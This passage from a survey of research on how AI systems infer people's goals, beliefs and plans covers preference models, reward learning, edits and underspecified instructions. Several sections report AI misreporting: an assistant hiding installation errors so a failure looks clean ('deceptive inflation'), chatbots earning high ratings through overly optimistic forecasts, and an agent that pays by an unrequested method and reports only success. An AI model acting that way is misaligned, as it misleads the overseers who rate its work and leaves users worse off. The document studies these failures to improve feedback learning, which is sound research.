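Suppose the large model gives a 20% chance that someone who wants wine will open the fridge next, and training raised the small model's estimate from 10% to 30%. The weight for opening the fridge triples from 0.20 to 0.60. The weight for all other actions falls from 0.80 to 0.62, because the small model's estimate for them fell from 90% to 70%. Normalising these weights gives a 49% chance of opening the fridge. Bayes' rule is then used to compare the two hypotheses in the question.

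On the benchmark, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 69% when it supplied the likelihoods without this correction. A trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 76%, and the two together scored 81%. The combination still scored about 80% on versions of the stories set in places such as a medieval castle or outer space.

AutoToM, another method from 2025, uses a language model to propose hypotheses and estimate likelihoods, and automatically chooses which mental states to represent. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran AutoToM with newer models. The table combines the two teams' results on the 600 questions. The teams prepared the videos differently, so small gaps between their figures mean little.

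| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the small model's correction | 81.3% |
| AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash | 80.2% |
| AutoToM with GPT-5.2 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with extended reasoning | 73.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 65.0% |

AutoToM improved both newer models by 11 to 13 points. But GPT-5.2 gained most of that just by reasoning for longer, so some of AutoToM's advantage may come from the extra computation. AutoToM also accepts only text, so it depends on a good description of the scene. In a grid world where someone is about to put two coloured objects together, Gemini-3-Flash scored 68% when given a picture, but AutoToM scored 47% with the same model.

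These methods are also slow. On the household questions, AutoToM used about 16 times as much computation as the small model Qwen3-4B used alone. An assistant helping someone lay a table has to update its guess at every step, quickly enough to be useful before the table is laid.

### Rewarding a model for explaining actions

MindZero moves the slow calculation into training. A small language model takes a person's actions so far and proposes several goals, each with a probability. Training rewards it for proposing goals that make those actions likely. Training does not use the person's true goal, which matters because nobody has a large supply of true goals outside a simulator.

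For proposed goals m₁ to m_N with probabilities q₁ to q_N, and observed actions a, the reward is

$$R = \sum_i q_i \big[\log P(a \mid m_i) + \log P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum is high when the model puts its probability on goals that fit the actions and are plausible to begin with. The last term, the entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

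Suppose the model proposes that someone is either setting the table or loading the dishwasher, and that likelihood times prior is 0.08 for setting the table and 0.02 for loading the dishwasher. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is setting the table is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80%.

| Probability given to table / dishwasher | Reward without entropy | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −2.53 | −2.53 |
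| 80% / 20% | −2.80 | −2.30 |
| 50% / 50% | −3.22 | −2.53 |

The full reward is highest when the model's probabilities exactly match those given by Bayes' rule. Without the entropy term, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the hypothesis it rates most likely, however weak the evidence.

MindZero still needs estimates of how likely a person's actions would be under each possible goal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues got these from a planning program in the grid world and from a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, in the household. So although the method needs no labelled goals, it still relies on assumptions about how people act, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. If the larger model's estimates of how people behave in kitchens are wrong, MindZero will learn the same errors.

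The larger model also rates how plausible each goal is, so a goal such as putting an apple in the dishwasher gets a low prior. Without this check, the small model could propose that the person wants every object in the apartment, which would fit any object they picked up.

### Does the help save time?

In the household test, a helper watches someone move objects around a simulated apartment, infers the goal and fetches things. The researchers measured speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus 1. A speedup of 19% means a job that takes 119 steps alone takes 100 with help. A planning program played the person in 16 test episodes, and the versions of the helper differed only in the model that inferred the goals.

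| Source of the inferred goals | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% |
| MindZero without the plausibility check | 17.0% |
| MindZero with a single hypothesis | 10.3% |
| MindZero without the entropy term | 5.2% |

MindZero did better than Qwen3-235B, the model that scored its guesses during training. Scoring how well a goal fits some actions is presumably easier than proposing the goal, so a small model can learn to propose better goals than the model that scores it would.

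The last two rows are good evidence that a helper should account for its uncertainty about a person's goal. Someone who has picked up one plate could be laying the table for two or for four, or clearing up. A helper that considers only one goal commits too soon. A model without the entropy term can list several goals but tends to put nearly all its probability on one of them, and it did worse than the model that proposed only one.

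With only 16 episodes, MindZero's small lead over Gemini-3-Flash is weak evidence that it performs better. The large models also ran without extended reasoning, because the helper had to respond in real time. One of the two test apartments was also among the training apartments. In the grid world, MindZero achieved a speedup of 23 to 25%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved none because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning round. That comparison is less fair, since only MindZero's prompt included the information that the person always fetches the nearest object first.

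Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then replaced the simulated person and completed four household tasks on a computer. MindZero sped them up by 19.7% on average, Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4% and the untrained Qwen3-4B by 2.6%. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but with only 12 participants, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. On one task, the untrained model's wrong guesses slowed people down. They needed 47 steps alone, 58 with its help and 44 with MindZero's.

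The study shows that a small model can infer real people's goals well enough to save them time. But the experimenters chose the tasks, as in the Lumière study, so the students were not pursuing plans of their own.

### Goals from a menu

MindZero's household prompt lists five kinds of task, such as setting the table or filling the fridge, along with 11 kinds of object and five places to put them. It also specifies that the person will do only one kind of task and take everything to the same place. With up to two of each object, this still allows 177,146 possible collections for each destination. But it doesn't include the goal of someone who moves the plates to reach something behind them.

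Offering fewer options makes the task easier still, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives a rough estimate of how much. If a system picks the right goal over one wrong goal 81% of the time, its odds of being right are about 4.3 to 1. Against 19 wrong goals, all as plausible to the system as the first, it would pick the right one 4.3/(4.3 + 19), or 18%, of the time. Real alternatives are rarely all equally plausible, so this is only an illustration, but a score of 81% on two-option questions clearly does not mean that a system would find the right plan 81% of the time in someone's kitchen.

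A system can also identify a person's goal without recovering the beliefs behind it. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places and wrongly believe that some of them are closed. From earlier walks and the first half of the current one, the network identified the destination 36% of the time. A Bayesian method that was given the rule the pedestrians use to choose their routes was right 35% of the time. But the network was poor at identifying which places a pedestrian believed to be closed, with an F1 score of 33%. This score combines the share of these beliefs that the network found with the share of its predictions that were correct. A version with no representation of beliefs predicted destinations about equally well.

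An assistant may be able to predict where someone is going without knowing what they believe. But to recognize that someone needs to be told a cafe is open, it has to know that they think it's closed. Its accuracy at predicting destinations doesn't show whether it infers such beliefs correctly.

### Shoppers with plans of their own

Doering and colleagues used a simulation because records of real behaviour are not labelled with what people believed or wanted. Without those labels, a researcher can check whether a model predicts a person's next action, but not whether it does so for the right reason.

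*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic data, the screen activity of people shopping on Amazon. The data include clicks, searches, copies of the pages, interviews and questionnaires. For every action, Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructs the options the shopper could see, then proposes several beliefs that could explain the choice. It combines these into seven possible descriptions of the shopper. Processing one person's sessions, about 275 actions on average, cost roughly $79.

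The researchers gave the best portrait to the same model and asked it to predict the shopper's next action. It was exactly right 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.1% with no portrait and 17.1% with a portrait based on the shopper's own interview and questionnaires. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred portraits may suit the task better simply because they describe particular shopping episodes, so the result does not show that clicks reveal more about people than interviews do. The closest they came to testing a plan was asking the model to predict whether a session would end in a purchase. It was right in 62 of 90 sessions with the inferred portrait and 58 without one.

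They also compared the model's estimates of 46 shoppers' personalities with the shoppers' own questionnaire answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. Estimates from a single portrait were off by 0.95 on average, worse than the 0.84 from assuming every shopper matched the published population averages. The model tended to rely on stereotypes, such as assuming a careful shopper was an anxious introvert. Combining seven portraits reduced the average error to 0.76.

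Keeping several interpretations open helped, as it did with MindZero. But part of the improvement probably came from the formula for combining the portraits, which pulls uncertain scores towards the population averages. The average correlation between estimated and reported traits was only 0.10, and its confidence interval included zero. Giving every shopper the average score of these 46 people would have produced a smaller error, 0.66, though that requires knowing their answers. So there is little evidence that the system could tell one shopper's personality from another's.

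Describing someone's tastes and habits is also different from inferring their plan. A careful shopper who compares eight air fresheners may be about to buy one, or may be checking prices before going to a shop. The tests did not measure whether models could tell which.

One could ask the shopper about their plan. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) studies what users are thinking during real conversations with language models. To test plan inference directly, researchers could have people write down what they intend to do next, without showing the model, and compare their answers with the model's guesses. The comparison would take some judgement, because people describe the same plan in different words and at different levels of detail. Some people would also have little to write down because their plans were still incomplete.

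## What plan lies behind a comparison, a rating or an edit?

People who give feedback often judge something unfinished, such as a two-second clip of a robot, half a proof or a draft they plan to cut up. To say whether it is any good, they have to consider where it is heading, so their verdict depends on an imagined future that the system does not observe. This makes feedback harder to interpret than we might expect from people who, unlike shoppers clicking on products, know they are passing judgement.

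### Reward so far and distance from the best

Picture a corridor of eight cells, with a robot in the third and its goal in the eighth. Each step costs 1, and arriving is worth 10. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Most people would prefer the first clip, but the model that Christiano and colleagues used does not predict this. It applies the Bradley–Terry rule to each clip's total reward (the partial return):

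$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)}}$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two clips. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour:

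$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_T)\Big), \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) \,-\, \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right)}}$$

V*(s) is the most reward the robot could still collect from position s, and s₀ and s_T are its first and last positions in the clip. At d steps from the goal, V* is 10 − d. The robot starts five steps away, so V*(s₀) is 5. Taking two steps towards the goal gives a reward of −2 and raises V* to 7, so the regret is 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0. Taking two steps away also gives a reward of −2 but lowers V* to 3, so the regret is 5 − (−2 + 3) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

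Knox and colleagues also compare two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because only the second has lost anything so far. Someone who rates each clip out of ten might mark the second car down for the scrape or up for the escape, and we could not tell which from the number alone.

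The formula above assumes that actions have predictable effects. When results depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues score the decision and ignore the result, so buying a bad lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge by either decisions or results.

Under partial return, a system also cannot learn from comparisons of equally long clips whether every step should earn 2 more, because raising both totals equally does not change a Bradley–Terry prediction. This is harmless when the task has a fixed length. But if a robot gained 1 for each step it took to reach a goal, instead of losing 1, it would do best to wander forever. In that task the extra reward would change regret, because it alters which moves are best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model would always reveal the best ways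 to behave, and that partial return offers no such guarantee.

### How people compare clips

Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game to see which model fits people better. A van on a 10-by-10 grid earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move also lowers the score, and there are small bonuses for coins and small penalties for roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

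A model's loss is the average negative log probability it gave to choices that were not used to fit it. The loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for tossing a coin. The regret model therefore gave a typical choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for the coin. Regret did better, but neither model came close to explaining everything people did. People also took account of where a clip ended. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, they tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

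The researchers then learned reward functions from these choices and worked out how a van should drive under each. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 choices or more, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 90. Its advantage would have been larger if the researchers had not collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model led to worse driving than a random policy.

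The participants knew the true rewards and had practised the game, so they had a fair chance of recognising a good move. The regret model depends on evaluators being able to do this, so it should fit less well when they know less than the system they are judging.

How people compare clips also depends on what they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of game and changed only the wording of the question. Asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly towards partial return, and asking which path showed better decision-making shifted them slightly towards regret, though the second effect was not statistically significant with nine people per group. In another experiment, people who were trained to use partial return in one game and then tested in a different one followed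 it less closely than untrained people followed regret. This is good evidence that regret is closer to what people do unprompted, at least in small games with clear rules.

Another remedy is to show evaluators clips that leave less of the future to imagine. If two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the two models make identical predictions. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask people to compare whole trajectories instead of short segments, to limit the harm from a wrong model of how people choose.

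Comparisons of complete chatbot answers seem to have the same advantage, but the user may still have work to do after the assistant has finished its answer. The user who picked the long draft for their slides was choosing a starting point for their own work.

### Imagining a different future

In the regret formula, V* is the value of the best continuation in the world as it really is. Evaluators may have something else in mind. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace V* with a function V that represents whatever the evaluator expects to follow, whether or not they are right:

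$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(B_1 - B_2)}}, \qquad B_i = \sum_{\sigma_i} r + V(s_{T_i})$$

They call B the bootstrapped return. In one of their examples, an evaluator wrongly believes that a grid wraps around. An evaluator could make the same mistake about the corridor and think that a step left from the first cell leads to the eighth. After the robot took two steps away from the goal, this evaluator would believe it was within one step of the goal.

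| How the evaluator judges | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away | Chance of choosing the first clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Reward so far plus true prospects | −2 + 7 = 5 | −2 + 3 = 1 | 98% |
| Reward so far plus prospects if the corridor wraps | −2 + 7 = 5 | −2 + 9 = 7 | 12% |

The evaluator wants the same thing in every row. But a system that knows the real corridor, and assumes the evaluator knows it too, could explain the last row only by supposing that something valuable is at the left end. It would mistake a false belief for a preference, like the observer who concluded that the person outside the closed cafe had wanted a walk.

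A system that leaves out V makes a related mistake, because it treats reward that people anticipate as reward they have already received. In chess, for example, people often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, so such a system would learn to value capturing queens for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward models in Christiano and colleagues' experiments showed signs of this mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which concerns this kind of error, models choices with the same formula.

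Marklund and Van Roy tested their approach on two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid and the other believed the robot could pass through them. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far more than one person would make. Comparing clips that end in the same place speeds this up, because V is then the same for both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends only on what happened along the way.

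The simulated evaluators followed the formula exactly, but real people may not. If evaluators instead judge by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover what they want, even from unlimited data. The method also learns a single V for each dataset, whereas developers usually pool the judgements of many people, who may expect different things.

Suppose evaluators compare two half-finished reports, a careful outline and some rough prose. If the assistant carries on, the outline will lead to a report worth 9 and the prose to one worth 6. If it stops now, the outline is worth 2 and the prose 5. Evaluators who expect it to carry on will choose the outline 95% of the time, and those who expect it to stop will choose it 5% of the time, even though both groups have the same tastes. If half expect each, the votes split evenly and the assistant learns nothing. If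 all of them expect it to carry on, it learns to write outlines. If it then always stops there, people get the option worth 2 instead of the one worth 5.

### Unfinished reasoning

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to chains of reasoning. They argue that people who judge an unfinished argument imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. In their illustration, one line of reasoning follows the best path and another leads toward a worse result. An evaluator who imagines the first turning out well prefers it, but one who imagines it going wrong may prefer the second.

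Their method, RePO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the text so far, q, and the next step, o, RePO defines regret as

$$\text{Reg}(q, o) = V^{\pi^*}(q) - Q^{\mu}(q, o) = -\alpha \left[ \log \frac{\pi^*(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)} - \bar{D}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*) \right]$$

The first expression is the value of continuing as well as possible, minus the value of taking step o and then letting μ, the model that wrote the text, continue. In the second, π* is the best policy, π_ref is the model before training, and α sets how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref. DPO already uses the logarithm. The new term, D̄, measures how far μ's later steps depart from those of the best policy, so a promising step counts for less if μ continues poorly after it.

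During training, RePO uses the rest of the recorded answer as its sample of the continuation, and does not infer what the evaluator imagined. If an evaluator marked a step down because they expected it to fail, but the recorded answer went on to succeed, RePO would interpret the judgement using a continuation the evaluator did not have in mind.

The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. The first two columns give win rates according to judge models, and the last two give the percentage of mathematics problems solved. KTO is a rival method based on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

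| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.9 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| KTO | 52.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 55.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO on all four tests but KTO on only one. The mathematics comparison is also biased towards RePO, because Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO, their own method, which ended up with a learning rate ten times as high as the others'.

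The results provide little evidence about whether people imagine continuations, since no people took part in making the training data. GPT-5-mini scored complete answers for the first two tests, and a program checked final answers for the mathematics. RePO may work well because it accounts for which model wrote each answer, and that would be useful whatever evaluators have in mind. A direct test would be to show people half-finished reasoning, ask how they expect it to end, and check whether their expectations predict their choices.

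### Judging with hindsight

Evaluators who have seen what happened next do not need to imagine it. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects language models acting as judges. The tasks took place in a simulated household and often required steps in a certain order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. Six models scored the first step of successful attempts that started from positions where the agent could have put the object down too early. The models saw either the record up to that step or the whole attempt.

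All six gave higher scores when they saw the whole attempt. The average score from JEV, a commercial model built for such judgements, rose from 0.41 to 0.59. This increase alone is weak evidence of better judgement, because all of these attempts succeeded, and a judge that gave higher scores to everything in a successful attempt would produce the same increase.

A second experiment addresses this by comparing actions within the same attempt. It used 462 attempts, each with at least one action that completed a subgoal and one that changed nothing. JEV received each full attempt and answered one of two questions about every action.

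| Type of action | Will the task succeed? | Did this action help? |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a subgoal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changed nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Hindsight helped JEV tell useful steps from useless ones only when the question was about the individual step. A question about the whole attempt has the same answer for every action in it, so the scores barely differ.

A small model trained only on whether it completed the task succeeded 72.8% of the time. Its success rate rose to 82.9% when training also used JEV's hindsight scores for whether each action helped, but fell to 69.3% when training also used JEV's scores for whether the task would succeed. JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge can recognise a useful step afterwards without being able to plan it.

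Liu and colleagues told the judges the goal, so they needed hindsight only to see how each step contributed to it. When the plan is hidden, later events can also reveal the goal. In the slides example, copying bullet points into a slide file revealed the goal, so a judge who saw this would have good reason to reinterpret the earlier choice of draft.

Collecting ratings in hindsight can also protect people from overly optimistic forecasts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, note that someone who rates an assistant straight after a conversation has to guess how its advice will turn out, so the assistant can earn a high rating by making that guess too optimistic. They found that training shopping chatbots on immediate ratings could make customers more satisfied with the conversation but leave them worse off. The researchers therefore simulated the consequences of each purchase before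 collecting ratings. In a study with real users, the chatbot trained in this way was better at helping people achieve their goals, and people were more satisfied with it.

The person making slides could likewise rate the draft after the talk. That rating would reflect the plan without the assistant having to infer it. But it would come days later, and it might reflect a broken projector or a hostile audience. Liu and colleagues' results suggest asking whether the draft helped rather than how the talk went.

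### When evaluators miss part of what happened

Evaluators can be wrong about the past as well as the future. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who see only part of what a system did and fill in the rest from their beliefs. In one example, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages, so a failed installation leaves a log with no errors.

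Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 5, a partial one 3 and a failed one 0. One assistant fails and hides the errors. The evaluator sees a clean log, thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, and values the result at 4. Another assistant reports an error and manages a partial installation, which the evaluator correctly values at 3. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives the evaluator a 73% chance of preferring the assistant that failed. A system that assumes evaluators see everything would learn that failing silently is better than partial success.

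Lang and colleagues identify two behaviours that such training can encourage. One is deceptive inflation, where the system makes its work look better than it is. The other is overjustification, where it gives up some real value to make a good impression, for instance by spending time on a detailed log that nobody needs.

A system that knew what the evaluator believed could correctly interpret the preference for the clean log as a preference for an installation that has probably worked. Lang and colleagues show that knowing the evaluator's beliefs is sometimes enough to recover what the evaluator wants, but that in other cases several reward functions still fit, however much feedback there is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows that the system's model of those beliefs need not be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to include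 the true one, and suggests that large pretrained models could help to supply it. Such a model would also have to cover hidden plans, since how someone interprets a clean log depends on what they are about to do with the software.

### What an edit reveals

An edit shows what a person wanted instead of the draft they were given, while a comparison shows only which of two drafts they preferred. Developers also don't have to ask for edits, because people edit drafts for their own purposes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework in which an assistant uses past edits to write a description of what the user prefers, such as "bullet points, brief". The aim is to reduce the total amount of editing, measured by the number of word fragments the user inserts, deletes or replaces.

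Their algorithm, CIPHER, handles each request in four steps:

1. It finds the most similar past requests and retrieves the descriptions it stored with them.
2. A language model combines these into one description and writes a draft to suit it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are substantial, the language model writes a new description to explain them. Otherwise CIPHER stores the one it has just used.

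CIPHER does not change the language model, and users can read and correct its descriptions of their preferences. Gao and colleagues tested it on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the user for 200 rounds of each. CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those from the methods they compared it with.

CIPHER has no representation of a plan, but the test did not require one. Each type of document had one purpose and one fixed set of preferences. The simulated user always wanted encyclopedia articles as bullet points for taking notes, and news stories retold in playful language for children. CIPHER did not know the type of document, but it could find similar documents, which always had the same purpose. Inferring preferences directly from edits is enough when similar requests serve similar plans, as may be the case for someone who writes a progress report to the same manager every month.

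The slides example breaks this pattern. Suppose a user turns 60% of their project summaries into slides and sends the other 40% to a client as letters, and nothing in the request shows which is coming. CIPHER would store a preference for bullet points after a slides week and a preference for full sentences after a letter week. If it used only the most recent stored preference, it would be wrong 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). If it combined many and followed the majority, it would always write bullet points and be wrong 40% of the time. More edits would not help, because each stored preference correctly describes what the user wanted that week.

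The user may also leave no edits to learn from. Someone who accepts the long draft and copies parts of it into a slide file has rewritten it thoroughly, but in another program, so CIPHER would treat the draft as unedited and store the description that produced it as a success. Its next summary would also be long, which would suit this user if they were making slides again and wanted plenty of raw material, but not if they wanted something short to send.

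Gao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may depend on information missing from the request. Their general framework also gives the assistant access to things like the user's screen and calendar, although their experiments supplied only documents. A calendar entry for a talk on Thursday might be enough to distinguish the slides weeks from the letter weeks. CIPHER could then retrieve the right description without inferring a plan, if the user had entered the talk and the similarity measure gave that one line enough weight.

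## What did the user expect the assistant to do?

People rate and edit work that an assistant has already done, but when they give it an instruction, they have to imagine the work. They usually have some idea of how the assistant will do it. If they are wrong about what it knows or can do, it may follow the instruction exactly and still produce a result they didn't want.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot picks the shortest plan, which is to pay immediately from the current account. This empties the account and triggers overdraft fees that the customer can't pay. The customer may have forgotten to mention the card, or may have assumed that the chatbot knew.

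Users may not notice when an assistant does something they didn't expect. In an example from *SPEAR* (2026), an agent is booking a flight when it finds that the company's payment account has expired. It pays another way and reports only that the booking is complete. A user who rates this booking will base the rating on what they assume the agent did, like an evaluator who sees a clean log after a failed installation.

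### A goal with something missing

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, define the problem formally. They describe a state of the world as the set of facts that are true in it. Let G_H be the facts the user asks for, and G* all the facts the user wants, including the unstated ones. T(π, I_R, D_R) is the state that results if the assistant carries out plan π, given the real starting state I_R and the real effects of its actions D_R. The stated goal is misaligned if there is some plan π for which

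$$T(\pi, I_R, D_R) \supseteq G_H \quad \text{but} \quad T(\pi, I_R, D_R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

In the bank example, G_H contains only "the rent is paid", while G* also contains "by credit card" and "at the end of the month". Paying immediately from the current account achieves G_H but neither of the additional goals in G*.

By this definition, one bad plan makes a goal misaligned, even if the assistant would never choose that plan. Almost all everyday instructions are therefore misaligned. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that someone who asks for tea would never think to say that it should contain water.

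For the same reason, they argue, an assistant gains little by asking "Are you sure that's all?", since the user would honestly say yes. But the same user could easily answer "Would you mind if the tea had no water in it?", because it is easier to recognise a requirement than to list them all. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), for example, participants who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often did not specify a brand until they saw the agent going against their preference.

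### The tea and the ladder

An assistant can't ask about every fact in the world, so it needs a shortlist of facts to ask about. Mechergui and Sreedharan get one from the plan the user has in mind. In their example, a user asks a robot for tea and explains how to make it: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. Without further guidance, the robot would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

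The robot can't follow this plan, but it can simulate the plan in the world the user imagines. In the resulting state, there is tea, the tea contains good leaves, the ladder is by the cupboard and the robot has climbed it. If the user's plan would achieve everything they want, the true goal must be some subset of these facts. If the robot can bring about all of them by other means, it does so without asking the user anything.

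Otherwise it has to work out which facts matter. Mechergui and Sreedharan adapt Ramírez and Geffner's comparison of plan costs, and give each fact f a probability that depends on how well it explains the length of the user's plan:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi_H) - C(\pi_f)|}$$

C(π_H) is the cost of the user's plan, and C(π_f) is the lowest cost of any plan that achieves both the stated goal and f in the user's imagined world. The table applies this to the tea, with β = 1 and every action counting as one step. The user's plan has five steps, while making tea with the poor leaves would take two.

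| Fact added to "there is tea" | Cheapest plan | Difference from the user's plan | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot has climbed the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder is by the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |

The plan alone can't show whether the user wants good tea or wants the robot to climb a ladder. Most people would dismiss the second idea, but the algorithm has no information about why people usually use ladders, so it queries the user.

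The assistant prioritizes questions likely to settle whether the job is possible. It stops asking if the user insists on something it can't do, or once it can achieve everything the user has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about. Here it only needs to learn that the ladder doesn't matter, but it averaged 4.2 questions over ten runs.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one condition from each goal and gave the simulated user mistaken beliefs about how actions work. The algorithm needed no questions in 13 of the problems. It avoided only about 10% of the possible questions in Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks. In one problem with planetary rovers, it still asked 29 questions on average, down from 55.

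The robot succeeded for the user in the 13 problems without questions, but it did not learn what the user wanted in any of them. It achieved everything the user's plan would have achieved, including any side effects the user did not care about. That is sensible for making one cup of tea, but an assistant that recorded every result as a preference would repeat the side effects, such as bringing out the ladder, every time.

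### Working back from a reward function

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, apply the same idea to people who specify a reward function instead of a goal. They assume that the user expects the agent to reach some states and avoid others, and that the user chose the reward function because they thought it would lead to that behaviour. The reward function is misspecified if a policy that is optimal for it in the real world violates one of these expectations.

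Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has confused the two, so they reward the agent for pressing the wrong switch and would reject any reward function that made it press the right one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that works both in the world the user imagines and in the real one.

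The example works only because rewards in their formalism attach to actions, and the agent can't act once it reaches either end state. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the confusion about the switches would do no harm. This is a reason to learn what outcome a person wants, and to be wary of rewards that reflect their ideas about how to reach it.

People do put such ideas into reward functions, so a method can't simply treat high-reward states as wanted and low-reward states as forbidden. They also leave out states they consider impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead work out which policies would be optimal in the world the user imagines. If one of these policies passes through a state, the user can't be counting on the agent to avoid it. If one of them skips a state, the user can't be counting on the agent to visit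 it. This leaves two lists:

- states that no optimal policy visits, which the user may want the agent to avoid
- states that every optimal policy visits, which the user may want it to reach.

The program then looks for a policy that respects both lists in the real world. If it can't find one, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "Do I need to avoid this?"

They tested this on small grid worlds in which the simulated user was wrong about things like the position of obstacles. The program asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size of the grid, and by design never violated an expectation. They compared it with a version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as evidence about a true one. This version violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But it was simplified and could not ask questions,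 so the comparison mainly shows that asking helps when the user always answers correctly.

### Places the user thought were unavoidable

Both methods need an exact copy of the world as the user imagines it, which a real assistant would not have. The method in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) needs only a set of possible versions. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist has never heard of the city's metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, which they want to see. They don't mention the centre because they think every route goes through it. The assistant sends them by metro, so they miss the centre.

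A bottleneck is a place that every route to the goal passes through. Tulli and colleagues use the bottlenecks in the user's possible maps as candidates for unstated goals. To test whether a place is a bottleneck, their program attaches a large penalty to it and checks whether any worthwhile route remains. The program then works out which combinations of candidates the assistant can visit on the way to the goal, and asks questions only if the assistant can't visit them all.

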